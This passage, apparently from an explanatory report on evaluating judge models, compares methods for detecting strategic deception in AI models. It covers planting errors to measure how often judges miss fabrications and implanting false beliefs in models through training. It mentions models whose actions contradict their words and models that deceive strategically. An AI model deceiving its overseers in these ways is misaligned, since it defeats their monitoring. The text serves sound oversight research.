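| Train a known belief into the model | Researchers choose the belief | The belief may not take hold, and checking it is as hard as before |
| Study models in realistic tasks | A model's actions can contradict its words | Behaviour has more possible explanations |
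| Train on simple deception and hope the detector generalises | This has worked in other areas of machine learning | Nobody can test whether it works on strategic deception |

They consider most of these useful but none sufficient. Their argument is strongest for properties that depend on intent. It does not rule out human audits of hallucination probes, because people can check whether a citation exists or a summary contradicts its source without knowing the model's intent.

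### Planted errors and checkable outcomes

Researchers can also test a judge against answers that come from neither a judge nor a rater. For example, they can plant errors at known places in correct texts, as in the Wikipedia test of the hallucination labels.

Planting is especially useful for rare kinds of error. A developer could plant 50 confident fabrications to measure how often a judge misses them. If such fabrications made up 2% of ordinary replies, a random audit would need about 2,500 replies to find 50. If the judge missed 30 of the 50 planted ones, the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate would be about 46% to 72%. The developer could also plant the same false details in hesitant versions of the texts to isolate the effect of tone.

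However, planted errors may differ from natural ones. A wrong date inserted into an otherwise accurate passage may clash with the surrounding text, while a model's own fabrication usually fits its context. If a language model writes the planted errors, they may also be of kinds that other language models can easily spot. Planting a false belief in a model may not work at all. Smith and colleagues cite experiments in which training on documents about a fictional fact sometimes failed to implant the belief, especially if the fact was implausible.

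Researchers can measure natural errors using checkable outcomes, such as whether a program passes its tests or a cited case appears in a court database. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a study of what judge models overlook, used such outcomes but also reported results that depended on a small language model to match a judge's complaints to marked errors. No person audited the scoring, and the paper advises readers to rely on the results scored against existing labels or by an automatic checker. But checkable outcomes cover only part of what a user cares about, since a real court case can still fail to support the argument that cites it.

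A developer can check the two methods against each other where both apply. For example, they could plant invented citations in confident and hesitant replies, then look up the citations a model produced by itself. If the judge misses about the same share of planted and natural fabrications in each tone, planted errors are probably realistic enough to test the judge on rarer errors of the same kind.
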